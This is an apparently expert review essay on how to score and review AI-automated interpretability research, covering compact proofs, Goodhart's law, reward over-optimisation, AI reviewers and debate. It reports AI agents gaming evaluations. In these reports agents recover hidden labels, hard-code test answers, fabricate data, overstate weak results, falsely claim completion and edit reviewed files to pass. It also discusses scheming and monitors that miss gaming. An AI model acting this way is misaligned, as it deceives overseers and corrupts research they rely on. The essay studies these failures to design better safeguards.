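The worked example in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The wiring looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

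"Always TRUE" is a very short description of the outputs, but it doesn't explain why these particular gates never produce FALSE. That is the fact to explain in surprise accounting, which counts each observation about the gates toward the total surprise.

| Facts pointed out so far | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
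| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four. To someone who has noticed only the final OR, each TRUE output carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, of surprise, and 256 of them carry 106.25 bits. Someone who has all the facts also knows that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so their OR is too, and the total surprise falls to zero.

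The pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by only 0.08 bits when it first appears, but the final explanation requires it. An automatic search that kept only clear improvements could discard it.

This method handles some awkward cases sensibly. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, a lookup table is a good explanation because nothing shorter exists. If the network generalises, an explanation of how it does so should have a lower total than a lookup table.

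Surprise accounting still requires a choice of language, however. Noting that the final gate is an OR takes one bit because the gates could only have been AND or OR. If there had been eight equally likely kinds, it would have taken three bits. For a trained network, researchers would have to decide in advance which structures were likely, and their decisions could change which explanation ranks best.

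ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This works for the example because its author built the circuit and knows how many choices went into it. For a language model, ARC expects to have to search for the explanation during training, to track how training shaped the network. It would start with a general form of explanation and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise the total surprise. ARC was still designing algorithms for this when it described the idea.

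### Compact proofs

The compression approach has gone furthest on very small transformers, where researchers can prove facts about the whole network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models got 99.92% of sequences right on average.

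The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the next smaller one, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to.

Gross and colleagues used this understanding to prove that each model has at least a certain accuracy. A proof consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument that the true accuracy can never be lower. They wrote 102 versions, which use different amounts of the explanation. Three of them show the pattern:

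| Proof | What it uses | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing: it runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The model's division into separate paths, and the fact that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

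The brute-force proof gives the best guarantee but requires no understanding. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Some of the shortest proofs guaranteed almost nothing until the researchers added tricks based on what they knew about the model.

The proof has to assume the worst possible value for every part of the model that the explanation leaves out. This avoids a problem with ordinary faithfulness scores, which can depend on whether researchers replace activations with averages or zeros. Assuming the worst also penalises false simplifications. Several proofs treat attention as if it depended on size alone, and they gave better guarantees for models where this was closer to the truth.

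A proof can't pass by luck or by pleasing a judge, so this is the most trustworthy score in this section. People still have to decide whether 95.3% for 34 million operations is better than 70.2% for 2 million. They also have to state what the model should do and on which inputs. That takes one line when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody knows how to write a similar definition of honest advice.

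A short proof with a good guarantee is strong evidence that the explanation captures real structure in the weights, because the program calculates the guarantee from those weights. But it doesn't show that the explanation is the only one, since two proofs could divide the same weights differently and be equally short, with equally good guarantees. Gross and colleagues also learned nothing fundamentally new about the models from the proofs, since they had already worked out the mechanism with ordinary methods.

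### What happens in larger networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think highly of compact proofs and describe scaling them to much larger models as an open problem. The main obstacle is noise. Suppose a network has 100 small unexplained parts, each of which can shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. If the shifts are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for all the shifts going in the same direction, which would add up to 1. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a one-layer model. When they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error became so large that the guarantee was useless, although the actual error was small.

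ARC concludes that guarantees of this kind are unworkable for large networks in the long run, and proposes relaxing the standard of proof. In a heuristic explanation, one assumes that parts of a network are unrelated unless somebody has pointed out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but that is the obvious estimate if the digits have no hidden pattern. On the largest-number models, ARC's heuristic explanation came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

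Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic estimate can be wrong. If an unnoticed part of the network cancels out a part that the explanation relies on, the estimate will miss it. ARC hopes to make such mistakes unlikely by searching thoroughly for structure. Someone would then have to judge when the search had been thorough enough.

*Heuristic explanations*, a summary of this line of research, gives its current goal as predictions about a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. Sampling estimates how often a model does something by running it many times, which works badly for rare events. If a model does something disastrous once in a million runs, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 runs will not show it. An explanation that predicted such events would be very useful, and people could check its method on behaviours common enough to sample.

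*Prospects for Alignment Automation* suggests that surprise accounting, or perhaps just a penalty on the size of the stored result, could also improve the held-out-task protocol by preventing the two outcomes in which scores rise without insight. This is plausible for the collection of helper networks. If 25 tasks each need a separate helper of a million bits, the total is 25 million bits, and a shared description of 5 million bits that helped equally with all of them would score better. The size penalty would push the agent towards structure that the tasks share, but a small file isn't necessarily readable, so a researcher would still have to work out what that structure was.

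## What happens to a proxy score when agents are selected or trained on it?

Suppose a researcher writes one description of a feature and it scores 90% in detection. Luck is as likely to have raised that score as lowered it. Suppose instead that an agent writes 45 descriptions and submits the one with the highest score. That description is probably better than most of the others, but luck has probably raised its score more too. Training on the score goes further, because the agent then produces more of whatever scored well, including anything that scores well by mistake.

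The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of problem in 1975. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that all fit this wording.

### Four ways a score can fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. A description tested on 20 passages can get a few right by chance, so picking the highest-scoring description selects for luck as well as quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

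In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches a region where the score no longer tracks the quality it was chosen to measure. For example, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is often easier to interpret when fewer of its features are active, but an SAE with an infinitely large dictionary needs only a single active feature per input and explains nothing.

Causal Goodhart happens when somebody changes the score without changing the quality behind it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters grades, which doesn't change what students have learned. An agent does much the same if it rewords a false description so that a language model can apply it more easily, which raises the detection score without making the description any truer.

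Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. According to a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A research agent rewarded for agreeing with published explanations has a similar reason to recall the paper instead of running the experiments.

### The best of 150

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four, and it is already substantial. Suppose a lab has 150 candidate explanations and gives each a score:

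score = true quality + error

Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 150 normal draws averages about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.7 on average.

How much of that is quality? For normal variables with mean 0, the expected quality of a candidate is

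score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The two variances are equal here, so the winner's true quality is about 1.9. Selection has helped a lot, since a random candidate would average 0. But reporting the winner's score would overstate its quality by a factor of two. With 10,000 candidates, the winner's score rises to 5.4 and its true quality to 2.7, so the gap between them grows with the number of candidates.

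*Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because a lab can correct for it with Bayes' theorem, which in this example means halving the score. To correct the scores of real explanations, a lab would have to know how large the errors are compared with the differences in true quality. Nobody knows that for faithfulness or detection scores, because measuring it would require a set of explanations whose true quality is known.

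The example also assumes that the errors are normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, the score and the true quality can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. If a score has occasional bugs, selecting from more candidates can lower the winner's true quality. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of a bug that adds 10 points to its score. Among 10 candidates there is probably no bug, and the winner's true quality averages about 1.0. Among 150 there is a 78% chance of at least one bug, and a bugged candidate then almost always wins, so the winner's average quality falls to about 0.6.

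### Over-optimisation curves

The best measurements of Goodhart's law come from reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Developers use their scores to train chatbots because asking a person every time would be too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using a large "gold" reward model in place of the human. It trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score, and then scored those answers with the gold model.

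They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most. They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so picking the best of 150 gives a *d* of about 2. The gold score followed these curves:

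best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* reflects the early gains and *β* the later damage. Under both methods the gold score rises, peaks and falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

With normally distributed noise, as in the example of the 150 candidates, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so such noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, because the answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the damage. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early.

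*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to them. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not solve the problem. Developers can retrain the reward model on fresh human feedback, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the one before.

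Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on the KL divergence. Once data is the bottleneck, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this well, though plain log *M* fitted almost as well in several settings. If the law also holds for human verdicts on explanations, which nobody has tested, a lab would need an enormous number of them to support a long search.

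Interpretability researchers would more likely use an LLM judge with a list of criteria, such as "names a specific role" or "cites an intervention". In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reward on medical and scientific questions. They trained with a weaker judge and checked the answers every 20 steps with a stronger one. On the medical questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the weaker judge rose to 72%. Generic criteria such as "well-organized" were part of the problem, because the same trick can satisfy them on every question.

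Yang and colleagues then left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no trick worked every time. On the scientific questions, this raised the late-training score from the stronger judge by up to 7 points. Leaving out near-duplicate criteria together helped further. But the score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change. The stronger judge can also make mistakes, so these figures may not include all of the damage.

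The true reward doesn't always rise at first, either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal model on surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, but the true reward stayed near zero throughout. Restricting the optimisation doesn't always help. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect for a case with five possible outputs. When the proxy overrated rare outputs, unrestricted optimisation raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40, while a more restricted method ended at 0.60. When the proxy overrated an output that was already common, the restricted method exploited that error too, and the true reward dropped to 0.04.

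### Agents with a nearly ideal score

Research agents can do impressive work when the score is good. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a 2026 Anthropic experiment on a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A strong model has to learn a task using only a weaker model's supervision, which contains many mistakes. The researchers have the correct labels but hide them from the agents and use them for grading. The score is

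performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

where each term is an accuracy. If the weak teacher gets 60% right and a student trained on correct labels gets 80%, a student that gets 70% has recovered half of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and recovered 0.97. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

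The agents had no fixed workflow, but each started from a different broad research direction and could read the others' findings and code. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the strong model train on its own predictions, and did worse. The researchers had expected some of the successful methods to fail. One method scored 0.75 by keeping only the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fitted the strong model's internal grouping of the data.

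The comparison with people somewhat favors the agents because they could submit as many predictions for grading as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially made the test set a validation set. The 0.97 is the best of many graded attempts, so some of it is probably luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a lead that large.

The agents also tried to game the score. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the luckiest of many random seeds, used feedback from the grader to recover hidden labels and, on a coding task, got the answers without using either model. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Capping submissions worked only when the limit was impractically low, at around ten in hundreds of hours.

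Results in other settings were mixed. The researchers tested two methods that the agents had found on the chat task in mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. In a third trial, which used Anthropic's production training system and the larger Claude Sonnet 4, the method improved the result by half a point. This was within the noise, though the researchers suspect that they adapted the method poorly.

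Testing on somewhat different data did not reliably expose the tricks. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited accidental patterns also did well on the harder held-out problems, presumably because those problems contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. They think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise safely. Interpretability is at a disadvantage because nobody has correct labels for the mechanisms of a language model, whereas the weak-to-strong team had correct labels that it could hide from the agents.

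### Agents that choose what to report

Selection can also happen before anyone computes a score, when an agent decides which of its results to show. Goodfire saw its agents do this in several ways. An agent that couldn't download a dataset made up data and drew the trend it expected. Agents described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", although random guessing scores about 0.5 on two equally common classes. Some agents' write-ups emphasised the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. In others, agents accepted 100% accuracy that came from a bug, similar to the bugs that let some candidates beat 150 bug-free ones.

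This testimony is worth taking seriously because it comes from people who use agents every day. But Goodfire gives no rates, so these failures could be common or just memorable, and its examples involve models as old as Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire has had some success with critic agents, which review an experiment afterwards or watch it as it runs. In one case, GPT-5 spotted an error in Sonnet 4's experiment code, but Goodfire doesn't say how many errors the critics miss.

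### Optimising an interpretability score

The closest experiment to training on an explanation score is in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Its agents invented new kinds of statistical model for tables of data, rather than explaining neural networks. They tried to make these models both accurate and easy for a language model to understand.

To measure understanding, the team gave GPT-4o a printed summary of a fitted model and asked it questions. For example, one model prints the equation *y* = 2.98*x*₀ + 1.97*x*₁ + 0.03*x*₂ + 0.01, and GPT-4o must predict *y* when *x*₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. Other questions ask which input matters most, or which value of an input would produce a given output. The interpretability score is the share of questions GPT-4o answers correctly. The agents could see 43 of these tests while they worked, and the team held back another 157.

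Nine runs produced 467 models. One of them, HingeEBM, predicted almost as accurately as the best existing method in the comparison and passed 71% of the held-out tests, compared with 17% for that method. But some agents cheated by writing answers to the 43 visible tests into their models' printed summaries, which the instructions prohibited. Those models did much worse on the held-out tests. With the suspicious models excluded, the correlation between visible and held-out scores was 0.65.

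Singh and colleagues also checked whether the new models were useful. They gave ten of the best to four data-analysis agents and compared the agents' reports with analyses by human experts. Average ratings rose by 8% to 73%, with the largest gains for the weakest agents. Pointing the agents to an existing package of interpretable models made little difference, so the improvement wasn't just due to the prompt.

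This is good evidence that optimising an interpretability score can produce something useful. However, GPT-4o also rated the final reports, so both measures may reflect some of its preferences. Singh and colleagues also did not test whether people find the models easier to understand. More importantly, HingeEBM prints a simple linear equation but makes its predictions with a more complicated formula. The equation is close enough to answer many questions about the model's behaviour, but it omits part of how the model makes its predictions. A model can still score well on the tests despite this omission, as long as GPT-4o's answers are accurate enough.

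### Which safeguards help

Held-out tests are the most useful protection against luck and memorised answers. In the example of the 150 candidates, the winner would score 1.9 on average in a second test with independent errors, which matches its true quality. But if half of the error variance came from a flaw that affects every test, such as a judge that scores short descriptions too highly, the winner's second score would average 2.8, although its true quality would still be 1.9.

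An agent can exploit such a flaw without seeing the held-out data. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that agents can often read the evaluation code or infer how it works, and tailor their solutions to it. It also tested whether language models could act as monitors and catch this by reading complete records of the agents' work. Every monitor missed many cases.

Adding a second score helps when its errors differ from those of the first. If the lab averages two scores with independent errors of the same size and picks the winner by that average, the winner's true quality rises from 1.9 to about 2.2. The benefit is much smaller if the scores come from two judges that both favour short descriptions. The best check therefore works very differently from the training score. For example, in its August 2026 study, Anthropic tested the winning method for reducing deception with a behavioural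 audit as well as benchmarks.

A lab can also write down its hypothesis, test passages and choice of ablation before it sees any results, and log every attempt. These records show whether a score of 3.7 came from a single attempt or was the best of 150, though they don't make the score more accurate. They also make it harder for an agent to present one success in a hundred as typical. Wen and colleagues note that agents record their failed attempts by default, which makes logging easy.

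None of these safeguards measures whether an explanation is faithful to the network's computation. If a network computes exclusive-or with the one-sided formula, an explanation based on the overlap formula will still predict its output on every held-out input. That explanation will also do well on a second behavioural score, and writing it down in advance won't reveal the mistake. An intervention could expose the mistake if somebody suspected it, but reviewers don't always notice.

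## Can human or AI reviewers judge what no score measures?

A good reviewer can object to something that nobody thought to measure. If an agent reports an ablation study that its code never ran, a careful reader of the code will notice. But careful reading takes hours, and Goodfire's researchers already can't keep up with their agents. One response is to have other agents review the work.

### An agent that reviews interpretability research

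*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI reviewer that runs on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Most AI reviewers read only the finished paper, but MechEvalAgent also gets the plan, code and data, and it can run the code.

The team tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. In ten, an agent had tried to replicate published work, including the indirect-object circuit. In another ten, an agent had investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm or recovers the intended word from a typo. The last ten were published projects by human researchers.

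MechEvalAgent marks each project against a checklist of pass-or-fail items in three groups:

| Group | What MechEvalAgent does | Examples of items |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Compares the plan, code, results and conclusions with one another | The conclusions match the recorded results; the report justifies its key choices; the main results have error bars or significance tests |
| Reproducibility | Runs the code, then has a fresh copy of the model repeat the study without seeing the report | The code computes what the report describes; the new numbers are within 5% of the old ones |
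| Generalisability | Tries the findings on new cases | The finding holds for at least one example on a new model; a new method works on a similar task |

Three human experts used the same checklist and reran the projects themselves, which took an average of 2.2 hours each. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human's. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of items. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported another 51 that they had not found.

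Some of these were easy for a busy reader to miss. One research agent calculated a correlation on only the first 20 examples without saying so. Its report gave 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full dataset. The human expert did not notice therror. Another agent wrote that its results "strongly supported" its indirect-object circuit, although the circuit recovered −4.2% of the model's performance. None of the agents' projects passed the item on error bars and significance tests, while 60% of the human projects did.

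When the team withheld the code, or let MechEvalAgent read it but not run it, agreement with the experts fell to about 45%. Running the code clearly matters, but the drop was so large partly because these restricted versions marked far too many items as failed. The experts passed most items, so by a rough count, a reviewer that passed everything would have agreed with them 80% of the time. Catching 67 of 87 failures is therefore better evidence that MechEvalAgent works than its overall agreement is.

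The comparison includes limited evidence about human reviewers. All three experts also co-wrote the study, and each project was judged by only one of them. Nobody measured how often two experts disagree, so we can't tell whether 80% is close to the best any reviewer could do.

The count of 51 extra failures also favors MechEvalAgent, because it reviewed every project three times and failed an item if any of the three runs did, while each expert had one attempt. When the team used a majority vote instead, agreement rose to 89%. Some disagreements were about what the checklist meant. MechEvalAgent and the experts gave the same verdict on redundant code only 30% to 40% of the time, mostly because MechEvalAgent flagged copied blocks that the experts accepted.

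### What the checklist leaves out

The checklist covers whether the evidence supports the claim, whether the work can be rerun, and whether the finding carries over to a new case, but not whether the question was worth asking. A team has to justify its choice of units, but any stated reason may be enough to pass, even if different units would have given a better explanation.

One item comes close to assessing mechanism. It requires tests confirming that each part of a circuit behaves as hypothesized in the plan. Those tests would catch a "name mover" that doesn't move names, but they would miss a wrong hypothesis that passes its own tests, as either formula for exclusive-or can when the map is flexible enough. The code would still rerun, and the finding would even carry over to a new model.

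Bai and colleagues claim only that failing points to a concrete weakness, not that passing guarantees good research. They would leave novelty, contribution and framing to people, citing a finding that AI reviewers are ten times less likely to comment on these. This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't make the human verdicts reliable. The NLP experts in the study by Si and colleagues barely agreed on which untested ideas were good.

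### Who evaluates the evaluator?

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about an early version of MechEvalAgent, Chenhao Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. He thinks automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers automate some of the evaluation too. But he added that nobody knows how to evaluate the evaluating agent. A third agent could check its work, but someone would have to check that agent too.

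In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter prompts and locked files largely solved the problem. Bai and colleagues also noticed that the agent was reluctant to give negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to pass weak work.

The chain of evaluators in this study ended with three people. They can reliably judge whether a program crashes, but it is less clear that they can judge generalisability, because Tan says human reviewers disagree about what it means. Some want the method to work on other tasks, while others want the finding to hold in other models or the broader lesson to apply in similar contexts.

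The chain could also end with planted errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of papers while a second team uses agents to look for them. This would make the reviewers' catch rate measurable. As with circuits that researchers build on purpose, a good result is reassuring only if natural mistakes resemble the planted ones.

### Why mistakes may become harder to catch

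Bowkis and colleagues expect the natural mistakes to be worse. They consider a lab that uses AI agents to estimate whether its next model is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that these agents are not scheming themselves, but argue that the lab could still end up confident and wrong.

Goodhart's law partly explains why reviews become less informative once an agent is trained on them. Suppose reviewers can catch 90 of the 100 mistakes in an agent's work, and training on their verdicts removes all 90. The work is now much better, but a clean review is weak evidence that it is correct, because reviewers can't detect the ten remaining mistakes.

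Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers may not look for them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the target model that it is being tested. In an interpretability study of test recognition, this kind of mistake would change the activations being studied.

Many agents may make the same mistake because they share weights, training data and training methods, whereas human researchers at different labs usually have less in common. Agents also produce far more work than people can read closely, and may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

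The current evidence supports only part of this. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. So agents do produce misleading work, particularly when a task is too hard. But Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their claim that the errors will become harder to catch rests mainly on the argument about training, with some support from the over-optimisation curves for reward models.

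### Ten explanations from one dictionary

Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If someone treats the papers as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory would undermine all of them.

A library of AI-written explanations could fail the same way. Suppose agents use features from one SAE to explain a model's good behaviour in ten situations, and one LLM judge approves every explanation. Each explanation concludes that the model wasn't reacting to signs of a test, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

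Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the dictionary has no feature for recognising tests, in which case the agents would miss it every time. The chance that all ten explanations are wrong is then at least 5%, even though each one still has a 20% chance of being wrong. Another 90 explanations from the same dictionary wouldn't lower that 5% minimum. The judge is a second shared weakness, because one biased towards tidy descriptions will approve the same kind of mistake each time.

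A panel of different judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had LLM judges pick the better of two answers and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. With *n* judges and an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel provides about as much evidence as

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent judges. Their main panel used five small open models with two prompts each. The correlation was 0.21, so these ten judges were worth about 3.5. The table shows other panels on a common set of 400 pairs.

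| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges come from different companies but share most of their blind spots. The formula implies that, at a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. On a second dataset, about safety, their majority vote was 68% accurate, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that more accurate models share more of their errors. It also found more overlap between models from the same developer,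 whereas Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier judges from the same company and those from different companies.

All of these tests used questions with known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. Nobody has such a set for explanations of real language models, so a lab couldn't measure *ρ*.

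### The case for optimism

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made a more hopeful case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), a few months before Bowkis and colleagues published theirs. He argues that researchers only have to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. In his view, people will be able to read and understand the model's work because it will be in their own field.

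He says the main gap is in hard fuzzy tasks. Anthropic's scalable-oversight research, which looks for ways to supervise AI on work that people struggle to judge, focused on these tasks for much of 2025 without making much progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks his team has labels for don't benefit from reasoning.

But Leike thinks a lab could work around a lack of research taste. It could train agents on examples of good taste, or let them try many things and then filter the findings. It could also have them replicate the most interesting results many times, or keep refining a list of criteria until it becomes hard to game.

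Trying many things is attractive in interpretability because most experiments take few resources, but somebody still has to judge which findings are interesting. Repeated replication would catch bugs and lucky results, but not a feature missing from a dictionary that every replication uses.

Jacob Pfau, who wrote the May paper with Bowkis, objected in a comment on Leike's post that an agent makes dozens of fuzzy judgements while it writes code, decides what to plot and picks out patterns to mention, so they don't come in a separate step that somebody can check. Leike replied that most of these choices don't matter much, and that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time. He is probably right about most of the choices, but it is hard to know which ones matter, since an early decision such as leaving out the MLPs can shape a whole explanation.

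Carlsmith is hopeful for a related reason. He expects automated empirical research to help a great deal with automating conceptual research. In an April post on X, Leike (2026) wrote that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes taste to evaluate. He said Anthropic had therefore assigned its agents to learning from weak supervision, since progress there would let them work on fuzzier problems. Leike's optimism therefore depends partly on whether methods for supervising such work succeed.

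### Splitting a judgement into parts

If nobody can judge a whole explanation reliably, people might judge its parts and combine the verdicts. For head 9.9, a reviewer could check separately whether it attends to the right name, whether it copies what it attends to, and whether removing it changes the answer. MechEvalAgent's checklist works similarly.

Bowkis and colleagues warn that some of the parts will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a specially trained model reveals about a natural one. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research. They add that existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain verdicts whose errors are correlated.

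Checks on the parts can also miss a problem with the whole. For example, every head in the indirect-object circuit passed the minimality test, but the circuit did badly in the worst-case test of completeness.

Using a different kind of judge for the parts may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a cheaper, faster type of model on marking work against written criteria. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of the other model's confident errors, even at higher effort. The results don't establish whether this comes from shared training, from reading the criteria too literally or from conventions that the human raters never wrote down. Unwritten conventions would be a serious problem in interpretability, where researchers rarely define what they mean by a "mechanism".

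### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, another of Bowkis's co-authors, and his colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each debater is meant to expose the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge can concentrate on that step.

Debate can modestly improve people's judgments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 participants on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They arranged the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false belief. The share of judges who picked the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each question had only two options, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected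 from guessing. Hearing from a single adviser made no significant difference. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. When several similar AI judges discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed when the judges were more diverse.

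In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Nearly all the improvement came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument did not make the verdicts more accurate.

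Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds on fuzzier tasks. But a single critique could suit interpretability well. If one model explains a network with the overlap formula, a critic could propose the one-sided formula and name a swap for which the two formulas predict different results. A program could then run the swap, so the judge wouldn't have to decide who argued better.

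Debate works only if the critic knows of a good rival explanation. If two copies of a model rely on the same dictionary, both may overlook the same missing feature, and the judge won't learn of it. Training debaters to win can also teach them to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues report that this happened in one 2026 study, where training against a weaker judge also improved accuracy in mathematics, while another found that debate training reduced reward hacking.

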